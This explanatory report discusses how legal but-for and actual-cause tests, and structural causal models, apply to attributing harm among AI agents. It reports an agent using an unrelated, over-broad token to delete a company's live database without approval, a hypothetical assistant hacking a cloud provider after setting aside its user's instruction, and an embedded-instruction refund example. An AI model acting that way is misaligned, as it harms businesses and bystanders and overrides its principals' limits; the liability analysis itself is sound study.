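# But-for and actual causation in attributing harm to one AI agent among many, and the logs each test needs

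## What it means to say that one agent caused a harm

Causal attribution in a multi-agent deployment means deciding whether one AI agent's action caused a harm when several agents, and the people and firms behind them, all had a part in the events. An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a large language model, to choose actions, and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a database connection. A multi-agent deployment joins several agents, often from different suppliers, into one system in which they pass messages and tasks to one another.

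Courts commonly ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is the but-for test. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed other definitions of causation for cases where that test gives an odd answer, such as when two events happen together and either alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Both approaches need evidence, and for software most of it is in logs, the stored records of what agents received, decided, sent and did.

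### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It searched for another and, in a file unrelated to its task, found an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to an outside service. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume holding the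 live data. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday people arrived to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered. So the harm was a weekend of interrupted service and emergency work rather than the permanent loss Crane had first described. That matters for attribution because something can be a cause of the outage without being a cause of any lasting loss.

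Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agreed with Crane's about the token and the command but differed on two points. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab wrote that tokens limited to one workspace or one project did exist, but that Railway's screens did not make clear which to pick, and that this token had access to the whole account. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate off-site copies and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The dispute over tokens matters because PocketOS's choice of token is a candidate cause only if it could have used a narrower one. Railway's design and the decision to leave the token in a readable file are candidate causes either way.

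Even this short episode has a long list of candidates:

| Candidate | Its part in the deletion | Who had control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Model (Claude Opus 4.6) | Generated the choice to delete a volume | Anthropic |
| Agent software (Cursor) | Gave the model its instructions and tools, and let the command through | Cursor's developer; PocketOS for its project rules |
| Credential (the API token) | Gave the agent permission to delete live data | Crane, who created it; Railway, which set what it allowed |
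| Tool (Railway's API) | Deleted at once, although the same deletion in Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour undo period | Railway |
| Human approver | None: nobody saw the command before it ran | PocketOS, Cursor's developer and Railway, each of which could have required one |

People who described the incident named different causes. Crane called it a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and left the question of the model for later. Abdelwahab focused on the over-broad token and on an old route into the API that lacked the dashboard's protections. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributed the deletion to the agent's misinterpretation of a routine task. These accounts can all be right, because a harm usually has many causes and finding one does not rule out the others.

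### How a multi-agent deployment works

The accounts of PocketOS mention only one agent. A deployment with several has at least an orchestrating agent and sub-agents. In the usual arrangement, as Srinivasan described it in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the orchestrating agent receives the user's request, breaks it into subtasks and delegates these to specialised agents, often built by other companies. Agent A from one company may hand work to Agent B from another, which calls Agent C from a third. The orchestrating agent selects agents while the job is running, so it may be that no person chose the combination that did the work.

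The orchestrating agent delegates a subtask by sending the sub-agent a message that describes it, perhaps with some data and some limits on what the sub-agent may do. The sub-agent later sends back a result. It has to get anything the message leaves out from its own standing instructions, its memory or its tools, or else guess. Two published protocols let products from different firms connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly links agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) links agents to one another.

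Each agent runs in a loop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, divides the loop into steps: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about both, forms a plan, selects an action from the plan, carries it out through a tool, and stores the result in memory for the next round. The selection can involve chance, so the same agent may act differently when given the same inputs. This is one reason it is harder to determine what an AI agent would have done otherwise than what a valve or a brake would have done.

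The deployment affects the world through tool calls, such as changing a record, sending a payment or deleting a volume. Tool calls also change what other agents later find in their shared state, which is the files, databases and task lists that several agents read and write. One agent can therefore influence another without sending it a message. Something written for one purpose can also end up serving another, as happened with a token left in a file at PocketOS.

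In an invented extension of the PocketOS case, an orchestrating agent tells a repair agent to clear the credential error before a deadline but doesn't mention that the volume is shared with the live system. The repair agent finds the token and asks an infrastructure agent from a third supplier to delete the volume, describing it as test data. The infrastructure agent complies. Only its name would appear on the call to Railway, but it acted on the repair agent's false description, which resulted from the orchestrating agent's omission. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call spreads through later rounds, and the failures that follow make it hard to see where the error began.

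A multi-agent system can also have many suppliers. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, distinguishes model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers who build agents on those platforms, deployers who use those agents in business, end users, and third parties who only suffer the effects. One company can have several of these roles, and a multi-agent deployment can involve more than one company in the same role.

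### Three questions that come apart

"Who caused this?" can mean any of three things:

1. Did this agent's action cause the harm?
2. Did some person's or firm's breach of a legal duty cause it?
3. Should that person or firm pay?

A hypothetical case in the IMDA paper shows how the answers can differ. Alice uses a personal-assistant agent and tells it to ask her before any high-impact action. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document hosted by a cloud provider, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the provider's servers to get the details. The intrusion causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then lose money to identity theft.

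Here the agent's action caused the harm on any ordinary view, but it is much less clear whose breach caused it. The browser tool worked as designed. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and even a worse one might have led to the same result, since the agent mentioned her instruction in its written reasoning and then set it aside because she was asleep. This inference depends on the written reasoning being a true account of how the agent arrived at its action, which the working group was careful not to assume. The group thought it possible that every party had taken reasonable care and the break-in had happened anyway. If so, a negligence claim fails because there was no breach, even though the agent's action caused the harm.

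Whether a party breached a duty does not determine whether it must pay, or how much. Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of fault. A careless party may also avoid some or all of the damages if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of loss. For example, the working group doubted whether anyone would foresee hacking from an assistant sold for restaurant bookings. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats the choice between strict liability and liability for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute over AI agents.

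### Why a finding about an agent is only a step

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot owe a duty, own property or pay damages, so nobody can win a judgment against it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in final form on 7 July 2026, rests on the same premise. The Taskforce is a group of lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law treats new technology. The law firm Freshfields concluded from this premise that responsibility has to fall on persons.

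In the Taskforce's view, English law does not make a firm vicariously liable for an AI agent's wrongs, as it can for an employee's. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party is vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system. It can also be liable where it has a duty it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, and the claimant then need not show that the decision to use AI was careless.

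The opposite approach, blaming the agent so that no person is liable, also fails. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan pointed out that when a chain of agents comes from three companies, the statute rules out this defence but doesn't settle which company is liable. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that, in public debate, talk of agents "going rogue" similarly draws attention away from the people responsible.

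A finding that Agent B's action caused the harm is a premise in a longer argument. The next step is to ask what some person did or failed to do about Agent B, such as how its developer trained or tested it, what access its deployer gave it, or what its user told it to do. The finding narrows that inquiry. A finding that Agent B's action made no difference to the harm can end it, because a defect that affected only that action made no difference either.

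### Who needs the answer

Engineers need to know which agent caused a harm so that they know what to repair. Qi and colleagues observe that without reliable diagnosis, attempts at improvement lack direction. In the invented example above, an engineer who rewrites the infrastructure agent leaves in place an orchestrating agent that omits vital facts. A victim may not care which agent did it when one firm runs them all, since that firm is the obvious defendant.

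The firm may also want contribution, which is a share of the damages from someone else who is responsible. It will have bought models, tools or whole agents from suppliers, and to recover from one of them it has to connect the harm to what that supplier provided. The IMDA group discussed a scheme in which victims could claim against any of several defined parties, who would then divide the loss according to their relative responsibility. Under such a scheme, the firms would have to establish causation in their dispute with each other, so the victim would not have to.

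Insurers face the same problem when a policy covers one firm's product but not another's. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* introduced the subject to actuaries through the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could read a user's email, deploy code and run commands on the user's machine. A regulator wants to know whether the fault lies in a component shared by thousands of other deployments or in how one company set it up, because the remedies differ. Public incident records already include some of this detail. For example, the PocketOS entry on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the agent, the model, the token with broad permissions and the cloud provider.

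According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic warned prospective investors that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its agents.

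### Terms, and the order of the work

Lawyers and causal modellers use some of the same words to mean different things. In law, for example, an "agent" is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and an AI agent is not an agent in this sense.

"Actual cause" is more easily misunderstood, because lawyers and causal modellers use it differently. US lawyers often use it for factual cause, the legal requirement that the conduct in fact brought about the harm, which courts usually check with the but-for test. Causal modellers use it for a cause of one particular event, which they contrast with general claims, such as that coding agents tend to damage databases. They define it within a structural causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that specify how each depends on others. The two usages agree in simple cases but differ if, say, two agents send the same deletion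 command at the same instant. Neither command passes the but-for test, so a lawyer who means "but-for cause" will say that neither was an actual cause, while a modeller may well say that both were. Expert witnesses who write "actual cause" in a report for a US court should therefore say which meaning they intend. It is safest to use "factual cause" for the legal requirement and "actual cause" for the modellers' definition.

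Proximate cause is the legal limit on which harms a party must answer for, among those it factually caused. The limit depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable and, despite the name, has little to do with nearness in time. US lawyers also call it "scope of liability", and the corresponding term in Singapore and England is "remoteness".

A log of what an agent did is different evidence from the agent's later explanation. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it produced a fluent list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* advised caution because such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them. The answer may be accurate, but the agent gave it after the event, in reply to a pointed question, so it is evidence of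 what the model wrote then. Evidence of the deletion itself would come from a stored copy of the command, with its time, the token and the volume's identifier.

Once the terms are fixed, the investigator states the harm and the candidate actions precisely and sets out how the events depended on one another. The investigator then applies the but-for test, because it is the simplest, followed by an actual-cause test if several events were each sufficient for the harm or one forestalled another. Re-running the agents from a recorded state with one thing changed can then check the answer against their behaviour. The legal questions come next, including what courts accept when a harm has several causes and how far down the chain of consequences liability reaches. Each step needs records, but according to Srinivasan, exchanges between agents typically go unlogged. She argued that without a record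 of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a claimant has almost no way to show which agent in the chain caused the harm.

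## Setting up the question and the causal model

Before applying any test, an investigator has to decide what counts as the harm, which act is under suspicion, and what to compare that act with. Each decision can change the test's result.

Suppose a company uses three AI agents to pay its suppliers. Two checking agents, A and B, examine each invoice, and a payment agent sends the money. A fraudster submits an invoice for $40,000. Agent A approves it at 10:00:00.120, agent B approves it at 10:00:00.480, and the payment agent pays it at 10:00:00.900.

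### Describing the harm

The company could describe the harm as this payment or as the loss of $40,000 that day. Suppose that a batch program processes any invoice still unpaid at noon and would have paid this one. Then the payment agent's act determined whether the company paid at 10:00 or at noon, but not whether it lost $40,000 that day.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a forest fire with the same structure. Heavy rain in April prevents a fire in May, and lightning then sets the forest alight in June. On their definition of actual cause, the rain was a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire. Both descriptions of the company's harm are accurate, and which one to use depends on what the company wants compensation for. The harm is the 10:00 payment if the company is claiming an overdraft fee that it paid because the money left before noon, and the day's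 loss if it wants its $40,000 back.

### Picking out the act

The agent that acted last may not be the one that caused the harm. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund, decides to comply, and then calls the refund tool. The call only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Similarly, the payment agent may have just followed its rule, in which case the approvals deserve more attention than the payment. There may also be no single decisive step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, point out that an annotator who labels one step of a failed run as decisive is making a judgement, and that correcting a different step might have prevented the failure just as well.

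A legal claim needs a narrower description of the act. According to Wright and Puppe's *Causation* (2016), legal responsibility requires that the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Suppose that agent A's supplier was at fault because A never compared the bank account on the invoice with the company's vendor records. The relevant act is then the missing comparison, not the whole approval. If the fraudster had already altered the vendor records to match, A would have approved the invoice even after comparing them. The approval may therefore have made a difference to the harm even though the missing comparison did not.

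The result of the but-for test can depend on which part of a breach the investigator removes. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, gives the example of Jane, who is walking home very drunk when a car swerves off the road and hits her. The example treats walking while drunk as a breach of her duty to other road users. The car would have missed her if she had not been walking there, but it would still have hit her if she had been walking there sober.

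### Choosing the alternative

Asking what would have happened without the act is incomplete until someone specifies what would have happened instead. Researchers who study failures of AI agents use at least three alternatives:

- No act. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete an event and re-run everything after it. The effect of event e is ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e), where τ is the recorded run and U measures how well a run turned out.
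- The correct act. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several corrections to a step. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.
- A typical act. Shah draws the act again from the same model in the same state, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times. Since the model's choices involve chance, the result is a proportion of runs that end badly.

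These can give three different answers about one approval. Suppose for now that A is the only checking agent, and that the payment agent treats a missing reply as approval. If A had not replied, the payment would still have gone ahead, so the approval made no difference. If A had correctly rejected the invoice, the payment would not have gone ahead, so the payment depended on the approval. Suppose also that the same model, given the same invoice 100 times, approves it 90 times. Compared with a typical act, the approval raised the chance of the loss from 90% to 100%.

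That last figure is small because the model nearly always misses this fraud. An engineer can conclude from it that the approval was not bad luck and that the model or its instructions need to change, but it does not clear the supplier. Trying more corrections can only raise the *CausalFlow* score, so a longer search makes more steps look responsible. An agent also sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help, so Canale and Soulis re-run its original action as well and credit a correction only with the improvement over that re-run.

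Broadbent argues that in court the law determines which alternative is appropriate, and that whether the breach made a difference is then a question of fact. Opposing lawyers will propose different alternatives. In *The Empire Jamaica*, an English case, shipowners breached their duty by employing an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. If the ship had stayed in port, it would not have crashed. But there was no reason to think a licence would have kept the pilot awake, and the court held that the breach did not cause the damage.

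Broadbent proposes that the alternative should be one in which the defendant merely meets the duty, not one in which it does so in a particular way that suits the claimant. Suppose that B's supplier had a duty to deploy only a certified version and deployed an uncertified one. Under this rule, the supplier could answer that the certified version would have approved the same invoice, and the claimant could not reply that the supplier might have deployed nothing at all. The rule is a philosopher's proposal rather than settled law, though it fits the outcome of *The Empire Jamaica*. An expert witness should ask the instructing lawyers which alternative to use, or report the result for each plausible one.

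### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes these choices explicit. Its exogenous variables get their values from factors outside the model, and the modeller takes those values as given. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables.

Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with another forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start the fire, F = max(L, M). If the fire needs both, F = min(L, M). Whether the wood is dry can be an exogenous variable. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so setting L and M fixes F, but starting a fire in some other way does not make lightning strike.

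An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match. If we then set M to 0, the forest still burns when F = max(L, M) but not when F = min(L, M).

The equations in these models are deterministic, so any randomness in a language model's output has to go into the exogenous variables. The models usually also exclude loops, so that the exogenous values determine everything else uniquely. AI agents send results back and forth, but the modeller can remove the loops by using a separate variable for each time step. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, do this for finite runs of multi-agent systems and obtain loop-free models that suit Halpern and Pearl's definition. They also observe that in engineered systems it is often more natural to change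 a rule than a single value. For example, an investigator might ask what would have happened under a stricter payment rule, as well as what would have happened if A had rejected this invoice.

### Three rules for the same payment

In the payment example, let A be 1 if agent A approves the invoice and 0 if it does not, and define B in the same way for agent B. Let P be 1 if the payment agent pays. The exogenous variables U_A and U_B stand for everything that led each checking agent to its decision, including the invoice, the agent's instructions and chance. So A = U_A and B = U_B, and both were 1 that morning. The equation for P depends on the payment agent's rule:

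| Rule | Equations | Values that morning |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Both approvals are needed | P = min(A, B) | A = 1, B = 1, P = 1 |
| (b) Either approval is enough, and the payment agent reads both together | P = max(A, B) | A = 1, B = 1, P = 1 |
| (c) The first approval triggers payment, and the payment agent ignores the second | T_A = A; T_B = min(B, 1 − T_A); P = max(T_A, T_B) | A = 1, B = 1, T_A = 1, T_B = 0, P = 1 |

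T_A and T_B record whether each agent's approval triggered the payment, and the equations for rule (c) assume that A's approval arrives first.

The list of events is the same under all three rules: an approval at .120, an approval at .480 and a payment at .900. Under (a) the payment needed both approvals, under (b) either one was enough, and under (c) only A's approval had any effect. Even with a perfect list of timestamped events, the investigator therefore cannot settle the question without the payment agent's rule, which has to come from the agent's code, configuration or instructions.

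Experiments can recover part of the rule. Withholding one approval stops the payment under (a) but not under (b) or (c). No experiment of this kind can distinguish (b) from (c), because they give the same P for every combination of A and B. To distinguish them, the investigator needs to know which approval the payment agent acted on. More generally, Halpern and Pearl point out that a model can support the claim that one cause pre-empted another only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. For example, if two people shot at a victim from opposite sides, the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

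The model can include T_A and T_B without assuming which approval triggered the payment, because that follows from a general rule and the order of arrival. Halpern and Pearl consider the objection that the answer is built into the model in their own example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. They reply with a version that has separate variables for each moment and one general rule. For the payment, the rule would be that an approval triggers payment if no earlier approval has already done so. Applying this rule at .120 and again at .480 shows that A's approval triggered the payment. The investigator can look for evidence of both the rule and the order of arrival.

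### Leaving out the infrastructure

Only endogenous variables can be causes in Halpern and Pearl's definition, so a modeller who leaves something out rules it out as a cause. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures how much this can matter when a model omits infrastructure.

Sharma used a simulation in which software agents handle problems with customers' payments, with one order per episode. Four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, receive news of events through messages, which the simulator can delay, duplicate, drop or reorder. In the model, the customer's order and the message faults determine which messages arrive and when. The messages determine what each system shows, the agent acts on what it has seen, and its actions determine the loss, so the infrastructure can cause harm only by misleading the agent.

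To know the right answers in advance, Sharma started from orders that the agent handled without loss, injected known faults, and confirmed that a loss appeared. There were 545 episodes. In 169 a single fault caused the loss, and in 126 it took two faults together. Another 70 were overdetermined, with two faults that were each enough. In the remaining 180 the faults did no harm and the agent lost money by its own choices. Every episode also contained harmless faults, so that finding any fault at all was not enough. These are the shares of episodes in which three of the methods identified the cause:

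| Method | One fault | Two faults together | Overdetermined | Agent's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Also repair faults, one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the minimal sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method that used only the agent's steps as variables attributed to the agent all $114,383.40 of the loss that the infrastructure had caused. In one simulated episode, a customer's payment for a $24.99 order had settled, but the message reporting this never reached the payment processor. The agent checked the processor repeatedly, saw no payment and escalated the case, which left the merchant $28.00 worse off. The agent-only method attributed this loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the money had arrived.

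Repairing one fault at a time is a but-for test on each message. It fails on overdetermined episodes because the other fault still causes the loss, so each fault appears to make no difference. Sharma therefore searched for a minimal sufficient set, the fewest messages that prevent the loss when repaired together. "Sufficient" here means enough to prevent the harm, not enough to cause it. In a separate comparison covering $82,488.60 of infrastructure loss, repairs based on the agent-only method recovered 0% of the money, compared with 82.4% for one-at-a-time repair and 100% for minimal sufficient sets. Finding such a set took an average of 2.3 re-runs per episode, compared with 280.1 for dividing the loss among all the messages using Shapley values, a standard way of sharing a total among contributors.

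Faults can reduce losses. One agent shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and across the simulation the faults reduced its losses by a net 6.8%, because acting on the missing message would sometimes have been a mistake.

These results have clear limits. Sharma tested deterministic programs rather than language models, so every re-run was exact. How the methods compare when an agent's choices involve chance is an open question. The simulation used only one environment, and the alternatives to each agent step came from a fixed menu of seven. The agent-only method was a simplified stand-in for methods such as Shah's. Its model had no variable for a message, so, as Sharma acknowledges, it was certain to score zero on infrastructure faults. The perfect score for minimal sufficient sets is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Sharma constructed the episodes so that removing the planted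 faults removes the loss, which is what the method searches for. Overdetermination occurred in only 5.6% of the episodes with infrastructure loss, but this figure is not an estimate of the rate in real systems. Two conclusions do apply beyond the simulation because they follow from logic. A model cannot identify a cause that it has no variable for, and repairing faults one at a time cannot find two faults that are each enough to cause the loss.

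In the payment example, suppose the vendor database gave both checking agents the fraudster's bank details. A model containing only A, B and P would attribute the whole loss to the agents. Adding a variable V for the database's answer makes the database a possible cause too. The agents' suppliers will want V in the model, and the database company will prefer to treat it as background.

### Disputes over the choice of variables

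Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, distinguish disputes about a model's equations from disputes about its variables. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the equations are objective, because they describe what would happen under interventions, which people can in principle check. If the experts disagree about whether one approval was enough, they can submit a test invoice with one approval. The choice of variables is partly subjective, so verdicts about actual causation are relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it focuses the argument on which model represents the events better, a question lawyers already argue about.

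The obvious worry is that each litigant will draw a convenient model. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that a lawyer must be able to justify a model and that the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Their criteria, applied to the payment, are roughly these:

- The verdict should settle down as the modeller adds variables. If it keeps changing, the other side can fairly object to stopping at a convenient point.
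- Each variable needs enough values. If A can only be "approved" or "did not approve", the model treats silence and rejection as the same thing, although they led to opposite results above.
- Variables should not be logically related. "A approved" and "A approved within a second" cannot both be variables, because it makes no sense to set the first to false and the second to true.
- The values of one variable should exclude each other. A variable for whose approval reached the payment agent, with the values "A's" and "B's", has no place for the case where both did.
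- Conditions at different times need different variables. If the payment depends on the account balance and the balance depends on the payment, using one variable for the balance before and after makes the equations circular.

Halpern's (2014) *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* shows that the first criterion matters, because adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely, even if every new model preserves all the relations among the old variables. The switching stops if the definition considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Under suitable assumptions about normality, extra variables can then turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. Under rule (c), for example, both approvals count as causes in a model with only A, B and P, but adding T_A and T_B makes B's approval a non-cause. An expert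 who wants to rebut a finding of causation should therefore look for a missing intermediate step.

Halpern and Hitchcock worry that relying on normality gives the modeller "too much flexibility", because anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the actual events as more normal than every alternative. They suggest basing the ranking on outside sources, such as how often things happen, an institution's policies, how a part is supposed to function, legal standards and the terms of a contract. In the payment case, an approval policy the company wrote before the fraud is better evidence of what was normal than a ranking an expert prepared for trial.

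Even with all these criteria, more than one model may be defensible. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, notes that philosophers have no complete account of what makes a model suitable, although they widely assume that a variable's values should be exclusive and exhaustive and that different variables should represent distinct things. McDonald also argues that causation is relative to assumptions about what could have gone differently. For example, the parties might disagree about whether the payment agent could have refused an invoice that both checking agents had approved. The payment agent's instructions and its list of tools that morning would be evidence.

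## Applying the but-for test

Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out the American version of the but-for test. The Restatement is a summary of US law that courts often follow, although it does not bind them. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces the section's final wording, under which a person's conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. English courts ask the same question. LawTeacher's *Causation Lecture* quotes Lord Denning, who said in a case about a fall from a platform without guard-rails that a fault is not the cause of damage that "would have happened just the same, fault or no fault". Guard-rails would probably have prevented the fall, so their absence was a cause. In both countries the claimant normally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the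 fault.

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, express the test as an intervention in a structural causal model. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some other value, x′, such that setting X to x′ prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. This matters only when X stands for several events together.

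The second condition is looser than the legal test, because any alternative value that would have prevented the harm satisfies it. An expert who uses the formal definition should therefore state which x′ they used.

### The payment, step by step

In the payment example, agents A and B both approve a fraudulent $40,000 invoice and a payment agent pays it. Testing A's approval takes four steps:

1. Hold the background fixed. U_A, U_B and the payment agent's rule stay as they were that morning.
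2. Change the act. Replace the equation A = U_A with A = 0, meaning that A rejects the invoice.
3. Recompute everything downstream of A.
4. Compare the new value of P with the actual value, which was 1. If P is now 0, A's approval was a but-for cause.

The test of B's approval works the same way. These are the results under the three rules:

| Rule | If A had rejected | If B had rejected | But-for causes |
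|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both approvals are needed | P = min(0, 1) = 0 | P = min(1, 0) = 0 | Each approval |
| (b) Either approval is enough | P = max(0, 1) = 1 | P = max(1, 0) = 1 | Neither approval |
| (c) The first approval triggers payment | T_A = 0, T_B = 1, P = 1 | T_A = 1, T_B = 0, P = 1 | Neither approval |

Under (b) and (c), the formal definition accepts the two approvals together as a joint but-for cause, because changing both to rejections stops the payment. But a claim against A's supplier alone needs a finding about A, which requires one of the tests designed for redundant causes.

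Holding the background fixed still allows the effects of A's verdict to change. The equations above assume that B decides independently. Suppose instead that B looks up A's verdict and copies it, so that B = A. Setting A to 0 now makes B 0 as well, and under rule (b) P = max(0, 0) = 0. A's approval is then a but-for cause, although B's still is not. An investigator who froze B at "approved" would wrongly clear A, so the investigator needs to find out whether B read A's verdict in the 0.36 seconds between the two approvals.

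A claimant might also try to satisfy the but-for test by describing the harm more precisely. Under rule (c), a rejection by A would have delayed the payment by about 0.36 seconds, so A's approval was a but-for cause of the payment happening at exactly 10:00:00.900. This doesn't help the claimant, because no one is seeking compensation for the payment's exact timing.

### Removing only the careless part

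In a negligence case, the court changes only the careless part of the conduct. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, describes this as subtracting the unreasonable conduct from the facts. The limit matters for an agent with too much access, because its deployer usually had good reason to give it some access.

Suppose the company let its payment agent pay invoices of any size, but a careful company would have sent anything above $10,000 to a human reviewer. The right comparison is with a payment agent that had this limit. Comparing with a company that had no payment agent would wrongly attribute every payment to the excess access.

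| What the agent paid | What would have happened with the limit | Was the excess access a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent invoice for $6,000 | The agent pays it | No |
| The $40,000 invoice, where the reviewer would have phoned the real supplier | The reviewer discovers the fraud | Yes |
| The $40,000 invoice, where the reviewer would have checked only the altered vendor records | The reviewer approves it | No |

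The test can also divide a loss. Suppose the fraudster sends four invoices of $10,000 on one day, and a careful company would have capped the agent's payments at $10,000 a day. The first payment would have gone out even with the cap. If somebody would have noticed the fraud before the next day's payments, the missing cap is a but-for cause of $30,000 of the $40,000 loss.

PocketOS's agent deleted a live database using an account-wide token. Whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion depends on which one we imagine. With a token that could only change web domains, the deletion command would have failed, though the agent had already searched for one credential and might have searched for another. A token limited to a single project would have made no difference if that project contained the live database. The claimant therefore has to show that a suitably narrow token would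 have stopped this deletion, not just that the actual token was too broad.

Sometimes careful conduct would have reduced the chance of the harm without ruling it out. American courts have faced this problem in claims about toxic substances, where they have generally let a jury find causation when a study shows that exposure more than doubles the incidence of a disease, according to draft comments in the American Law Institute's Restatement. The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose a supplier carelessly deployed an uncertified checking agent that approves 8% of fraudulent invoices, and the certified version approves 3%. Of every eight frauds that the uncertified version approves, the certified version would have approved three, so there is a 62.5% chance that the breach made the difference. If the certified version approves 5%, the chance is only 37.5% and the claim fails. Both percentages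 assume that the certified version would not have approved any fraud that the uncertified one rejected. Under the comments, such group figures can be used when there is no more specific evidence about the individual case. For an AI agent, repeated test runs on the actual invoice may supply that evidence.

### Why the test comes first, and what it lets through

The but-for test is the right place to start, despite its results under rules (b) and (c). It needs only one comparison and, according to the same draft comments, resolves most causation issues. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case about business insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt similarly wrote that, in the vast majority of cases, if an event would have happened without an earlier event, the earlier event did not cause it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal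 statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers the test generally flexible enough for harms involving AI. The Taskforce expects the difficulty to be proving what an opaque system would otherwise have done.

A single act that passes the but-for test also counts as an actual cause. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) proves this for Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets the modeller hold some other variables fixed while changing the act. The modeller may also hold none fixed, which leaves the but-for test. An investigator therefore needs an actual-cause test only for acts that fail the but-for test.

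The test also allows a harm to have many causes. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt give the example of *Wayne Tank*, in which an employee left defective, untested equipment switched on overnight and a factory burned down. The fire would not have happened without both the defect and the employee's carelessness, so each was a but-for cause. The two approvals under rule (a) are also both but-for causes, and neither supplier can avoid that finding by blaming the other.

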